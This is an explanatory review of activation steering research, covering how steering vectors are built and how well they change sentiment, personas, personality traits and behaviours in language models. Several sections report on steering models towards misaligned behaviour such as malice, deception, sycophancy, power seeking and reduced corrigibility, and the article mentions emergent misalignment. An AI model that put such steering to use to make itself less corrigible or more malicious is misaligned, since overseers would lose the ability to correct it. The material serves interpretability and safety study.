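# Can activation steering capture complex behaviours, or only simple features?

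## What activation steering does and what makes a behaviour complex

Activation steering changes the behaviour of a large language model while it runs. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and uses them to compute the next word. Steering adds another list, called a steering vector, to these numbers partway through the computation. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two older ways of adapting a trained model: fine-tuning, which changes the weights (the billions of values a model keeps from training), and prompting, which changes the input. Steering changes neither the weights nor the input, so removing the vector immediately restores the original model.

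Researchers have steered sentiment and topic in this way since 2023, and they now also build vectors for deference to the user, malice and habits of reasoning. Making a restaurant review sound happier changes one quality of the text. Malice, however, may appear as a lie in one conversation and as cruelty in the next, and checking one's own work takes several actions in the right order. Whether a fixed vector can produce such behaviour depends on what makes the behaviour complex and on what the model could already do.

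### From text to activations

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer computes an update from that token's list and the lists of the tokens before it, then adds the update to the token's list. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

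A change to the residual stream at layer 13 reaches every layer above it. Those layers process the added vector together with the activations the text produces, so the same vector has different effects in different contexts, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out.

### A sentiment vector, step by step

Suppose the aim is to make a model write more positively. The work starts with a contrast set: pairs of texts that differ in sentiment and as little as possible in anything else. "The film was wonderful" and "The film was dreadful" make one pair, and the same two sentences about soup make another. Running all four through the model and recording the last token's activation at one layer gives four lists. Real ones have thousands of numbers. With three, they might look like this:

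| | Positive version | Negative version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (2, −1, 0) |
| Soup | (5, 3, 0) | (1, 4, 0) | (4, −1, 0) |
| Average | (4, 2, 1) | (1, 3, 1) | (3, −1, 0) |

The entry at the bottom right is the steering vector, v = (3, −1, 0). Its usual name is the difference in means, because it equals the average activation on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones. The third number is 2 in both film sentences and 0 in both soup sentences, so it seems to track the subject of the sentence, and it drops out. For N pairs, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, write the calculation as

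v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

where aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the activations on the positive and the negative member of pair i. Steering then replaces an activation h at the same layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. Take a neutral sentence, "The parcel came on Tuesday", with the activation (2, 2, 5). At α = 1 it becomes (5, 1, 5) and at α = 2 it becomes (8, 0, 5). At α = −1, which steers towards negative sentiment, it becomes (−1, 3, 5). The later layers carry on from the altered numbers.

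The arithmetic doesn't refer to sentiment, so any other difference that runs consistently through the contrast set also ends up in v. If all the positive sentences happened to be longer, v would point partly towards length. To limit this, *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) kept the topic fixed within each pair. One prompt announced good news, such as a place on a PhD programme, and its partner mentioned only an email about the programme. Venkatesh averaged the differences over 50 pairs in each of three small models, scaled the result to length 1 and added it to the models' activations on neutral sentences, such as one about borrowing a library book, at strengths from −20 to 20. Adding the good-news direction shifted the models' next-word probabilities towards words like "congratulations" and away from words like "noted" and "sorry". The experiment measured only the next word, and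 results can differ for a full written reply. Hundia and colleagues' method for predicting whether steering would succeed on a given example worked for one-letter answers on some datasets but became inconsistent once the models wrote freely.

A contrast set for a whole behaviour takes more work to build. One approach uses pairs of multiple-choice answers that differ only in the answer letter. In another, the model writes both sides of the contrast. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) gave a model one prompt that called for a trait and one that suppressed it. A second model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence (how fluent and consistent the text is). They kept the replies that passed on both scores and averaged the activations over all the words of each reply before subtracting one set from the other.

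### Strength and layer

The steering formula does not determine how strongly to steer. Too little strength has no visible effect, and too much ruins the text. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, capped their strengths because both a grading model and human readers judged the writing to be worse at larger ones. The highest usable strength also differs between directions. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), pushing a model towards joy left its prose fluent, while pushing it the other way, towards anger, produced garbled profanity.

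Between these limits the response need not be gradual. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats a steering vector as a shift in the odds that the language model assigns to a concept, such as a given personality. Steering adds to the logarithm of those odds, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve as steering increases. At log-odds of −4, the model shows the behaviour about 2% of the time. Adding 2 three times raises this to 12%, then 50%, then 88%, so most of the change happens in the middle of the curve. This account predicted held-out yes-or-no answers of Llama-3.1-8B with a correlation of 0.98, though yes-or-no questions are an easy test because they have only two possible answers.

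The best layer is usually in the middle of the model. Panickssery and colleagues found it at layer 13 in the smaller of their two Llama 2 models. It can also depend on the behaviour. Venkatesh found that good news had its largest effect at 53–66% of a model's depth and bad news at 14–27%, so even opposite sentiments may need different layers. Hundia and colleagues searched 22 layers at five strengths each, a total of 110 runs for every behaviour and model. To reduce the number of runs, they measured how far apart the positive and negative examples lie along v at each layer, relative to their spread. Steering only at the three layers with the clearest separation took 15 runs and recovered a median of 97% of the best layer's improvement on multiple-choice questions.

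### Removing a direction and comparing two

The opposite test to adding a vector is ablation, which removes the part of an activation that lies along it. With v̂ for v scaled to length 1, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gives the formula as

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

where h · v̂ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the products. The parcel sentence's activation (2, 2, 5) contains 0.4 of the toy vector v, so ablation turns it into (0.8, 2.4, 5). Steering adds the same amount to every activation, whereas ablation takes out however much is present. Adding a direction shows whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, and removing it shows whether the behaviour needs it.

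Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that ablating a single sentiment direction removed 76% of the models' above-chance accuracy at sorting film-review sentences into positive and negative. Removing almost anything from a model does some harm, so the effect needs to be compared with that of other removals. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, built eight emotion directions and removed the subspace they span, which is the set of all their combinations. On tweets, this lowered two small models' accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing random subspaces did, when the change was about the same size. On film-review sentences, the extra loss was about 0.6 points and not statistically significant. The emotion directions therefore matter to sentiment judgements,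 but any deletion of that size would do much of the same damage.

Cosine similarity measures how far two vectors point the same way, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular to −1 for opposite. It equals their dot product (u · v) divided by the product of their lengths. If a joy vector in the toy model were (2, −1, 2), its cosine similarity with the sentiment vector would be 7 / (3 × 3.16), or about 0.74. A formality vector of (1, 3, 2) would have a similarity of 0. Two unrelated vectors with thousands of entries nearly always have a similarity close to 0, so even a modest value can suggest a relationship.

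### Concepts as directions, and where the method came from

It is surprising that steering works, since adding values to roughly chosen memory locations in an ordinary program would produce nonsense. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and that this direction is much the same across many inputs. Ostermann and colleagues trace the idea to the arithmetic of word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". They hold that steering needs the hypothesis to be only roughly true. Sentiment fits the strict version imperfectly. According to *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), it has a shared direction plus further parts that depend on the situation and tone in which a word occurs.

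A sparse autoencoder learns directions without a contrast set. It is a separate network trained to break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction, which can serve as a steering vector.

In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single "sentiment neuron" in a text generator, and fixing its value changed the mood of the output. *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which takes its vector from one pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate". With a "weddings" vector at the best layer, an older model wrote about weddings in over 90% of its completions, up from roughly 2%. Sentiment was harder to steer. In a later version of the work, the model continued 40% of positive film reviews negatively with the love–hate vector, compared with 21% without it and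 27% when asked in words to do so. The steered text also scored far worse on a standard measure of fluency.

Panickssery and colleagues followed with contrastive activation addition, which averages over hundreds of pairs and is the source of the formula above. They went beyond mood to steer seven behaviours, including sycophancy and corrigibility, the willingness to let developers change the model. In the larger Llama 2 model, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted, though steering hardly changed sycophancy. By 2026 researchers had applied the technique to a commercial system. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotion words from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

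### Five ways a behaviour can be complex

Corrigibility is a more complex steering target than weddings, but "more complex" can mean several things. *Steering Clear*, an early study on artificial data, varied how densely features are packed in the activation space and how many attributes the vector has to control. For the behaviour of a working assistant, five kinds of complexity are worth distinguishing.

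A behaviour may have many facets. Malice, for example, is a disposition that shows itself in different ways across many situations, and each of those ways is a facet. A malicious assistant might advise a user to keep the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet, or mock a user who asks for comfort. Moskvoretskii and colleagues treat such dispositions as personas, the characters a model can speak as, including its default helpful assistant. They extracted an "evil" vector in several ways. All of the vectors worked, but each brought out a different facet, so a rise in the average malice score could come from one facet alone. There is also evidence that facets are linked. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad examples makes it behave harmfully in situations far removed from those examples.

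A behaviour may also be complex because it combines independent traits. A customer-service assistant might have to be cheerful, formal and brief, and having one of these traits doesn't guarantee the others. The obvious way to steer for all of them is to add several vectors at once, and *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors in combinations of up to four. The toy vectors for sentiment and formality are perpendicular, so adding one doesn't move the activation along the other. But the sentiment and joy vectors overlap, so adding the sentiment vector also moves the activation along joy, which could cause trouble when vectors are combined.

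Some behaviours depend on a condition. For example, a bank's assistant should decline to discuss an account until the customer has given the passcode. The steering formula h′ = h + αv adds the same vector before and after the passcode is given. Steering can therefore produce this behaviour only if the model's later layers already distinguish the two cases and respond differently to the same vector, or if the designer adds a gate, a rule that uses the current activation to decide whether to apply the vector.

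Other behaviours are sequences of steps. For example, someone solving an equation carefully finds an answer, substitutes it back, sees that it fails and starts again. A vector for doubt added at every token creates doubt even where the calculation is correct. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports vectors that make reasoning models backtrack more or less often, but backtracking more often doesn't mean backtracking at the right moment.

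Finally, a behaviour may need knowledge or skill. Answering in Thai takes no subtle disposition and no special timing, but it does take Thai.

### Setting off a behaviour and supplying one

That last kind introduces a second distinction, between a vector that triggers a behaviour the model can already produce and one that has to supply a behaviour the model lacks. Turner and colleagues doubted that steering could teach a new skill, but thought it was promising for drawing out abilities that ordinary prompts miss.

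Later measurements mostly support these claims. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) extracted vectors for twelve small tasks, such as naming antonyms and forming the past tense, on six models. Steering worked best on tasks the models already did well without it, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect existing abilities, but the correlations could also arise because easier tasks yield cleaner vectors.

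Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested this more directly in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. They compared LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to each weight matrix, with one trained vector per layer. Across 17 knowledge and reasoning tasks and 18 models, average accuracy was 0.620 without adaptation, 0.745 with LoRA and 0.746 with the vectors. The vectors are the same for every input, so whatever distinguishes one answer from another must come from the original model.

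The same researchers also tested steering before a model had formed the ability, using snapshots of OLMo-2-7B from pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while the constant vectors worked for 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the vectors worked for 38 to 41. By then pretraining had formed the ability, and adding a constant vector was enough to bring it out.

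The two cases are not perfectly distinct. Gröger and colleagues also trained vectors on a letter cipher and a word table with arbitrary rules that no model could have seen before, and the vectors did as well as LoRA. A trained vector can evidently store a small table, while the general ability to use a table comes from the model. They propose testing whether the gain extends to inputs outside the training examples. The vectors in *Beyond Owls* (2026) did badly on that test. One trained on a counting task with numbers up to 10 scored 0.0% on counts from 11 to 15, while a model trained on the task by changing its weights scored 11.1%.

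A model can have an ability that a steering vector fails to bring out. On nine behaviours, the trained vectors of Gröger and colleagues reached an average score of 0.68, while the best vectors extracted from activations, by methods including difference in means, reached 0.17. However, the trained vectors acted at every layer, which gave them more ways to change the model's behaviour than an ordinary steering vector has.

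Whether steering can capture a complex behaviour therefore depends on which part of it the model already has. If training never formed a skill, steering cannot activate it. Malice forms early in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract persona vectors after 0.22% of a model's pretraining, and these still steered the finished assistant. It remains open whether one direction can reach all the facets of a disposition. With combined traits, the model may have each trait but not the mixture. Turner and colleagues imagine a model that has learned from eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. There may be no prompt that gets eloquent mathematics out of it, but adding two vectors at once conceivably could, if they do not interfere. Steering a conditional behaviour depends on whether the model already distinguishes the cases, as it must to tell a correct passcode from a wrong one. For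 a sequence of steps, the model may lack only the timing. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that a model without reasoning training already has the separate reasoning steps. Its method uses a different vector to induce each kind of step in that model, and a classifier derived from a reasoning model to choose when to induce each one.

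## Which behaviours a single vector can steer

If a steering vector mainly brings out what a model can already do, some behaviours should respond to it far better than others. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered one model towards 50 behaviours, from punctuation habits to impressions of Marie Curie, to find where steering works. They concluded that it shifts a model's dispositions but cannot inject knowledge. Their scores differ greatly between kinds of behaviour, but missing knowledge explains the difference poorly.

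### Fifty behaviours on one model

Bas and Novak chose behaviours in five categories. The style and format cues include capital letters, em dashes and double spacing. The persona archetypes are stock characters such as a pirate, a vegan or a doctor. The personality traits are the five dimensions common in psychology, among them extraversion and neuroticism. The misaligned behaviours include deception, sycophancy, power seeking and hallucination (making things up). The public figures include Alan Turing and Albert Einstein.

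For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that call for it and five that call for the opposite or something neutral, and paired every prompt with 20 questions. They ran these 200 examples through Llama-3.1-8B and took the difference between the two sets' mean activations at layer 15, near the middle of the model. They added this steering vector at the same layer while the model answered 1,000 test prompts. Their prompting baseline was a plain instruction that began with "You are", described the character, and then gave the question.

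GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged the replies. It scored each one from 0 to 100 for the trait, using a separate rubric for every behaviour, and gave further scores for coherence and for relevance to the question. Each score is an average of the numbers the judge might have written, weighted by their probabilities. The mean trait scores for steering and for prompting Llama were:

| Category | Steering | Prompting | Difference |
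|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Steering was slightly ahead on personality and misaligned behaviour but far behind on characters and real people. Results for format cues varied widely. The vector for double spacing worked, while the one for capital letters often did worse than simply asking the model for them.

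The steered replies were also much less relevant and coherent than the prompted ones. Their mean relevance was 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models (Llama and a GPT-4 model), and their mean coherence was 49.3, against about 88. Many showed the trait but strayed from the question. These averages pool all five categories, so they don't show how many of the replies behind the 90.8 for personality would have been useful to the person asking.

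The damage may have raised some of the trait scores. Steering increased hallucination by more than 60 points over prompting, one of the largest gains in the study, and Bas and Novak interpret this as a sign that such failures are easy to amplify. But a model that can no longer follow a conversation will make things up whatever the vector represents. Bas and Novak didn't compare the hallucination vector with a random one that does equal damage, so we don't know how much of the gain is specific to the hallucination vector. They warn that the judge may score a caricature higher than a subtle, realistic portrayal.

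### More strength, then less behaviour

Bas and Novak varied the steering strength from 1 to 20. Trait expression rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Bigelow and colleagues describe an S-shaped curve, in which more steering always makes the behaviour more likely. Their curve is for yes-or-no questions, where even a badly disturbed model has to favour one of two answers. In free writing, a strong enough vector makes the text incoherent, and a judge can't find much personality in it.

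The best steering strength depends on how many examples the vector is built from. With the vegan persona, vectors built from few examples did best at low strengths, while vectors built from more examples kept improving at higher ones. Averaging over more examples probably removes noise from the vector, so less of the steering goes in irrelevant directions.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, mapped the curve on a much larger scale. They steered three small models towards 150 concepts, using 50 prompts and up to 45 strengths, and collected 1.4 million replies. A judge model sorted the replies into three outcomes: the concept is missing, the reply shows the concept and still answers the prompt, or the reply no longer makes sense. For example, when a model steered towards emojis is asked what machine learning is, it gives an ordinary definition at low strength,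 adds an emoji to the definition at a suitable strength, and prints a row of emojis at high strength. As strength rises, replies that miss the concept become steadily rarer, replies that make no sense become more common, and the success rate peaks in between.

The position and width of that peak vary greatly between concepts, and less between prompts. For some concepts, steering goes from having no effect to producing nonsense within a small range of strengths, while others have a broad usable range. A single strength applied to 50 behaviours will therefore be too weak for some and too strong for others. Strengths also don't carry over from one set-up to another. On two of the three models, vectors taken from a trained classifier needed roughly 20 times the strength of difference-in-means vectors for a comparable effect.

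More complex targets may also have messier steering-strength curves. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives the expected shape mathematically, and the prediction held more often than not on generated text. The curves were messier for concepts that seem harder, such as lying, than for easy ones such as joy.

The choice of strength could also decide which category looks most steerable. When Bas and Novak analysed steering strength, persona archetypes and format cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and declined earlier. Yet their category scores put personality traits more than 20 points ahead of the archetypes. Personality traits should not come out ahead on the same runs if they peak lower and decline earlier, so the two analyses presumably used different strengths or different data. The paper doesn't give the strength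 behind the category scores. Public figures come last in both analyses, but the ranking of the other categories is much less certain than it appears in the table.

### Traits, facts and the choice of layer

Bas and Novak attribute the gap to what each behaviour requires. Neuroticism affects how a model talks about any subject, and a vector can increase it. Imitating Marie Curie requires facts about her life, which they argue a vector cannot supply.

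Their own baseline rules out the simplest version of this. Prompting scored 89.1 on public figures, so the model already knows enough about these people to imitate them, and the vector fails to call that knowledge up. The inference holds only if the prompted model and the steered model are the same. The methods name Llama-3.1-8B for both, although one figure caption gives an older and larger Llama as the baseline. In their discussion Bas and Novak come close to the same view, since they suggest that a "Marie Curie vector" does not activate the biographical knowledge unless the context has already done so. The paper's January 2026 revision has the more neutral title *What Can We Actually Steer?*

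Averaging may explain why three words in a prompt can draw on knowledge that a vector misses. When the model reads 20 questions under the instruction to answer as Curie, each question calls up different facts, such as radium for one and Warsaw for another. The difference in means keeps what the 20 cases share, such as her manner, and shrinks the contribution of each particular fact to about a twentieth. A prompt leaves her name in the text, where every layer can combine it with the question. Nobody in this study tested this explanation, but it predicts the pattern Bas and Novak describe, in which steering changes the style of an identity but not its substance.

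The choice of layer may also be part of the problem. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, examined where in a model a fact becomes usable. The method takes the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into a next word and applies it to an earlier layer, to see whether the right word comes out. On Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google, the right word never came out at layers 0 to 15 for any of five kinds of question, such as arithmetic or naming the country of a capital city. The right words emerged between layers 18 and 24. But the information was present earlier, because a small network trained to correct the activation could recover more than 70% of the answers at layer 15.

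Adding a "Paris" direction to prompts whose answer was London had no effect at the middle layer but changed the answer at layer 22. In a second model, steering also worked only at a late layer. By contrast, a difference-in-means vector for refusing requests worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model.

A middle layer can therefore suit a disposition and be useless for a fact. Bas and Novak steered only at a middle layer, and they acknowledge that other layers might work for some of the behaviours that failed. Those could include imitating public figures, though Billa's targets were single words. Pushing a late layer towards "radium" would make the model say "radium", but answering a question about scientific ambition as Curie might have done requires much more than that.

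Vectors can draw on a model's knowledge under other conditions. Gröger and colleagues trained vectors that did so, but these acted at every layer, and the test questions named what the model had to recall.

Dividing behaviours into traits and facts doesn't explain every failure, because some, such as failing to write in capital letters, involve no facts. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, surface features such as emojis, upper case and bold type were the hardest to steer on all three models. Difference-in-means vectors produced these features in 9–12% of replies, compared with 21–30% for concepts such as asking a clarifying question and 20–27% for broader ones, such as speaking as a caring peer or mentioning machine learning. These rates pool every strength tested, which lowers the score of any concept that can be steered only within a narrow range of strengths. Still, if complexity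 were simply a matter of abstraction, surface features should have been the easiest to steer.

The behaviours that steer well seem to be those that almost any sentence can show to a greater or lesser degree. A reply about parcels, for example, can be more anxious or more agreeable. But an emoji belongs at only a few points in a reply, and the right fact about Curie depends on the question. Steering adds the same vector at every word, which suits anxiety and agreeableness better than placing emojis or choosing facts. This is a conjecture from two studies with different models and judges. Double spacing, a format that steers well, is consistent with it because the change is the same each time.

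### When the same vector works on one input and backfires on another

A category average also hides variation between questions. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report this variation in detail, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about a model's personality or its attitude to risk and power, and tested them on Llama 2 7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba.

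They measured the model's leaning by subtracting the logit of the answer that doesn't show the behaviour from the logit of the answer that does. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. They recorded this gap at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and called its slope steerability. If the gap is −1 at strength −1, 0.5 without steering and 2 at strength 1, the steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour it is supposed to produce.

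Negative slopes, where steering moves an answer the wrong way, were common. The corrigibility vector worked fairly consistently, but on several datasets nearly half the questions had negative slopes. On questions about preferring quick rewards, the individual slopes formed two separate clusters. The average effect on such a dataset can still be positive. If steering moves one answer by +3 and another by −1, the mean effect is +1, but the user who asked the second question gets the opposite of what the designer intended.

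Part of the variation came from features of the questions unrelated to the behaviour. Tan and colleagues had balanced the training data so that the desired answer was A as often as B and, where it applied, Yes as often as No. The vectors still worked better for one letter or word than for the other, and the favoured one changed from dataset to dataset. A vector that seems to make a model more self-aware may therefore partly be making it more inclined to pick A. On some datasets these biases explained much of the difference between questions. Better balancing can't remove them, because the data were already balanced.

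Steerability depended more on the behaviour than on the model. Datasets that were easy to steer on Llama tended to be easy to steer on Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Vectors also transferred reasonably well when Tan and colleagues added instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompt. Steerability with and without these instructions had a correlation of 0.89 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen. Vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, which is a problem for using steering to make a model do something it normally wouldn't.

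Some behaviours barely responded to steering, which suggests that a model may not represent them as a direction, or that what people regard as one behaviour is several separate behaviours inside the model.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined the examples behind each steering vector, using 36 of these multiple-choice datasets with Llama 2 7B. Steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, ranging from 3% on the most reliable dataset to 50% on the least reliable. It had larger effects and backfired less often on datasets where the activation differences for individual pairs of examples pointed the same way as their average, which is the steering vector.

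The toy example from the first section shows what goes wrong otherwise. Its soup pair had the difference (4, −1, 0). If the film pair had given (−4, −1, 0), the average would be (0, −1, 0), which is only about a quarter as long as either difference and has a cosine similarity of 0.24 with each. The large first entries cancel, leaving only the small part that both pairs happened to share, which may have little to do with the behaviour.

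Braun (2025) measured this cancellation in a master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The individual activation differences were about twice as long as the steering vector on the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long on the least steerable ones. Their lengths varied to a similar degree on all datasets, so the cancellation came mainly from the differences pointing in different directions. Braun concludes that adding a constant vector is too simple a method for behaviours that no single direction approximates well.

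If malice towards a lonely user and malice in financial advice produced very different activation differences, a contrast set that mixed them would yield a short vector that represented neither well. Low agreement among the differences is therefore a warning that a contrast set may contain more than one behaviour. High agreement does not necessarily mean that the vector will steer better. In the thesis, putting an instruction for or against the behaviour before each question made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better on average. The instruction is the same in every example, so some of the added agreement may come from its wording.

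### Whether separation predicts success

If the activations used to build a vector predict whether it will work, a developer could check before steering, but the published results on this appear to conflict. For each of their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak compared the distance between positive and negative examples with the trait score that steering achieved, and found essentially no correlation (−0.045, p = 0.756). Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found correlations between 0.69 and 0.82 on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety.

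The main reason is probably that they measured separation differently. Bhattarai and Alhanai's best measure is a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖v‖² / (S⁺ + S⁻)

where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector, S⁺ is the variance of the positive activations summed over all their entries, and S⁻ is the same sum for the negative ones. In the toy contrast set, v = (3, −1, 0) has a squared length of 10. The positive activations have a summed variance of 3 and the negative ones of 2, so the ratio is 10/5 = 2. If the examples lay twice as far from their averages, the vector would stay exactly the same, but the summed variances would quadruple and the ratio would drop to 0.5. A measure of raw distance can't tell these two cases apart. Braun and colleagues also scaled the gap between the two groups by their spread, and they too found that it predicted steerability.

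Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the raw quantity separately on their 26 personality datasets. The correlations with steerability were:

| Model | Squared length of the vector alone | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | 0.65 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the model Bas and Novak steered, the raw length of the vector predicts nothing, as they found. Dividing by the spread restores the relationship. The match with their result is less exact than it looks, because the rank correlation, which gives less weight to extreme values, was 0.49 for raw length on this model, while theirs was −0.12. It's also unclear what they correlated. They first describe separation as a difference between activations, but when listing their statistics they describe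 it as a difference between the trait scores of the positive and negative examples. If the second description is accurate, their result concerns the quality of the prompts and reveals little about activations.

The two studies also measure success differently. Bhattarai and Alhanai use the slope defined by Tan and colleagues, which measures how much steering shifts an answer. Bas and Novak use the average trait score of the steered replies, so a behaviour that the model shows anyway scores high even if the vector does nothing, and a behaviour with a strict rubric scores low even if the vector has a large effect. Their scores also come from free writing, where the inverted U lowers the average for any vector applied at a strength past its peak.

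Comparing very different behaviours can also hide a relationship. Billa found that the early appearance of the right word predicted steering success across 24 matched yes-or-no style concepts on five models, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. For example, continents steered well, while odd versus even numbers hardly steered at all. Across the five original question types, which differed in format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours are far more varied than those five question types.

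The two results are thus compatible. The ratio of separation to spread predicts how far a vector will move a multiple-choice answer, even when Bhattarai and Alhanai control for the layer or the dataset. Their explanation comes from artificial data with a planted true direction, where the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched that direction. A high ratio is therefore a sign that the vector points in the right direction. Whether the ratio also predicts a convincing persona in open conversation is untested. Computing it for Bas and Novak's 50 vectors, and comparing it with the gain in trait score at the best strength that keeps the text coherent, would largely settle the question.

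Crowding has a similar effect on single features from a sparse autoencoder. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that features whose directions lie close to many others are harder to steer, with correlations mostly between −0.2 and −0.5 on a small model. How often features were active together did not reliably predict how hard they were to steer.

In free writing, a model's activations can help predict whether steering will succeed. Fan and colleagues let a steered model write up to six tokens, ran the same tokens through the unsteered model, and trained a classifier on the differences in activations. On concepts it had not seen in training, the classifier sorted attempts to steer with difference-in-means vectors into too weak, successful and too strong, with an average F1 score of about 0.72 out of 1 (counting the three outcomes equally). It recognised overly strong steering most reliably,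 and most often mistook successes for attempts that were too weak. The direction of the shift in activations was more informative than its size. By using the classifier to choose which strengths to try for each prompt, they found nearly as many successes as a full search while generating about 11% as much text.

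## How one direction can change many behaviours at once

Bas and Novak found that steering produced misaligned behaviours about as well as a prompt did, even though malice takes a different form in each conversation and a steering vector adds the same numbers at every word. The usual explanation is that the model already represents what kind of character is speaking, and its later layers compute what such a character would do in each situation. On this explanation, a vector that changes the character also changes every behaviour that depends on it.

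### Keeping track of who is speaking

Models learn from text by many different authors, and a model that can tell what sort of person wrote one sentence will predict the next one better. A bully in a forum thread is likely to stay a bully when the subject moves from football to cooking. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many such characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. On this view, talking to a chatbot is much like talking to a character in a story that the model is writing, and the model can still simulate the other characters.

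*Many Are My Names* (2026) offers some support for the comparison with stories. It examines a group of sparse-autoencoder features, all but two of which are almost inactive when a model answers as the Assistant. On average, 76% of these features' activity occurred in stories and 19% in roleplay. Steering them moved the model between its Assistant and roleplay personas, so playing a character seems to use some of the same features as telling a story.

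If a model keeps track of the speaker, that information has to enter the computation somewhere and stay available to later layers. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for where this happens in two small models. For each of six personas, including evil, humorous and a chronically helpless "loser", they computed a difference-in-means vector at every layer and compared the directions across layers. The direction shifted gradually through the early layers, turned sharply at one layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B) and then hardly changed up to the last layer.

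Three attention heads were mainly responsible for the turn. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each layer of these models has about thirty. The same three heads stood out for all six personas, and steering at these heads alone was enough to produce the personas. The heads carry a different direction for each persona, so they can produce many characters. Izawa and colleagues also found that the heads mainly change style and have little effect on facts or on following instructions, so a model steered toward a villain persona may change how it talks more than how it acts.

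### Steering as a change of belief

Bigelow and colleagues give the idea a mathematical form. In their account, a model's answer y to a text x depends on hidden concepts, such as "the speaker is a psychopath" or "the speaker is an ordinary assistant". The probability of the answer is a sum over the possible concepts c:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x)

The first factor, p(y | c), is the probability that a speaker who fits concept c would give answer y. The second, p(c | x), is what they call the model's belief that the concept applies. In their account, steering changes this belief but not the first factor.

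Suppose a malicious speaker would advise keeping a lost wallet 90% of the time and mock a lonely user 60% of the time, and a helpful speaker would never do either. If the model assigns a 2% probability to the speaker being malicious, it gives the bad advice 1.8% of the time and mocks the lonely user 1.2% of the time. Raising that probability to 50% raises these rates to 45% and 30%. Changing this one quantity makes both behaviours more common, each to the extent that the model associates it with the malicious speaker.

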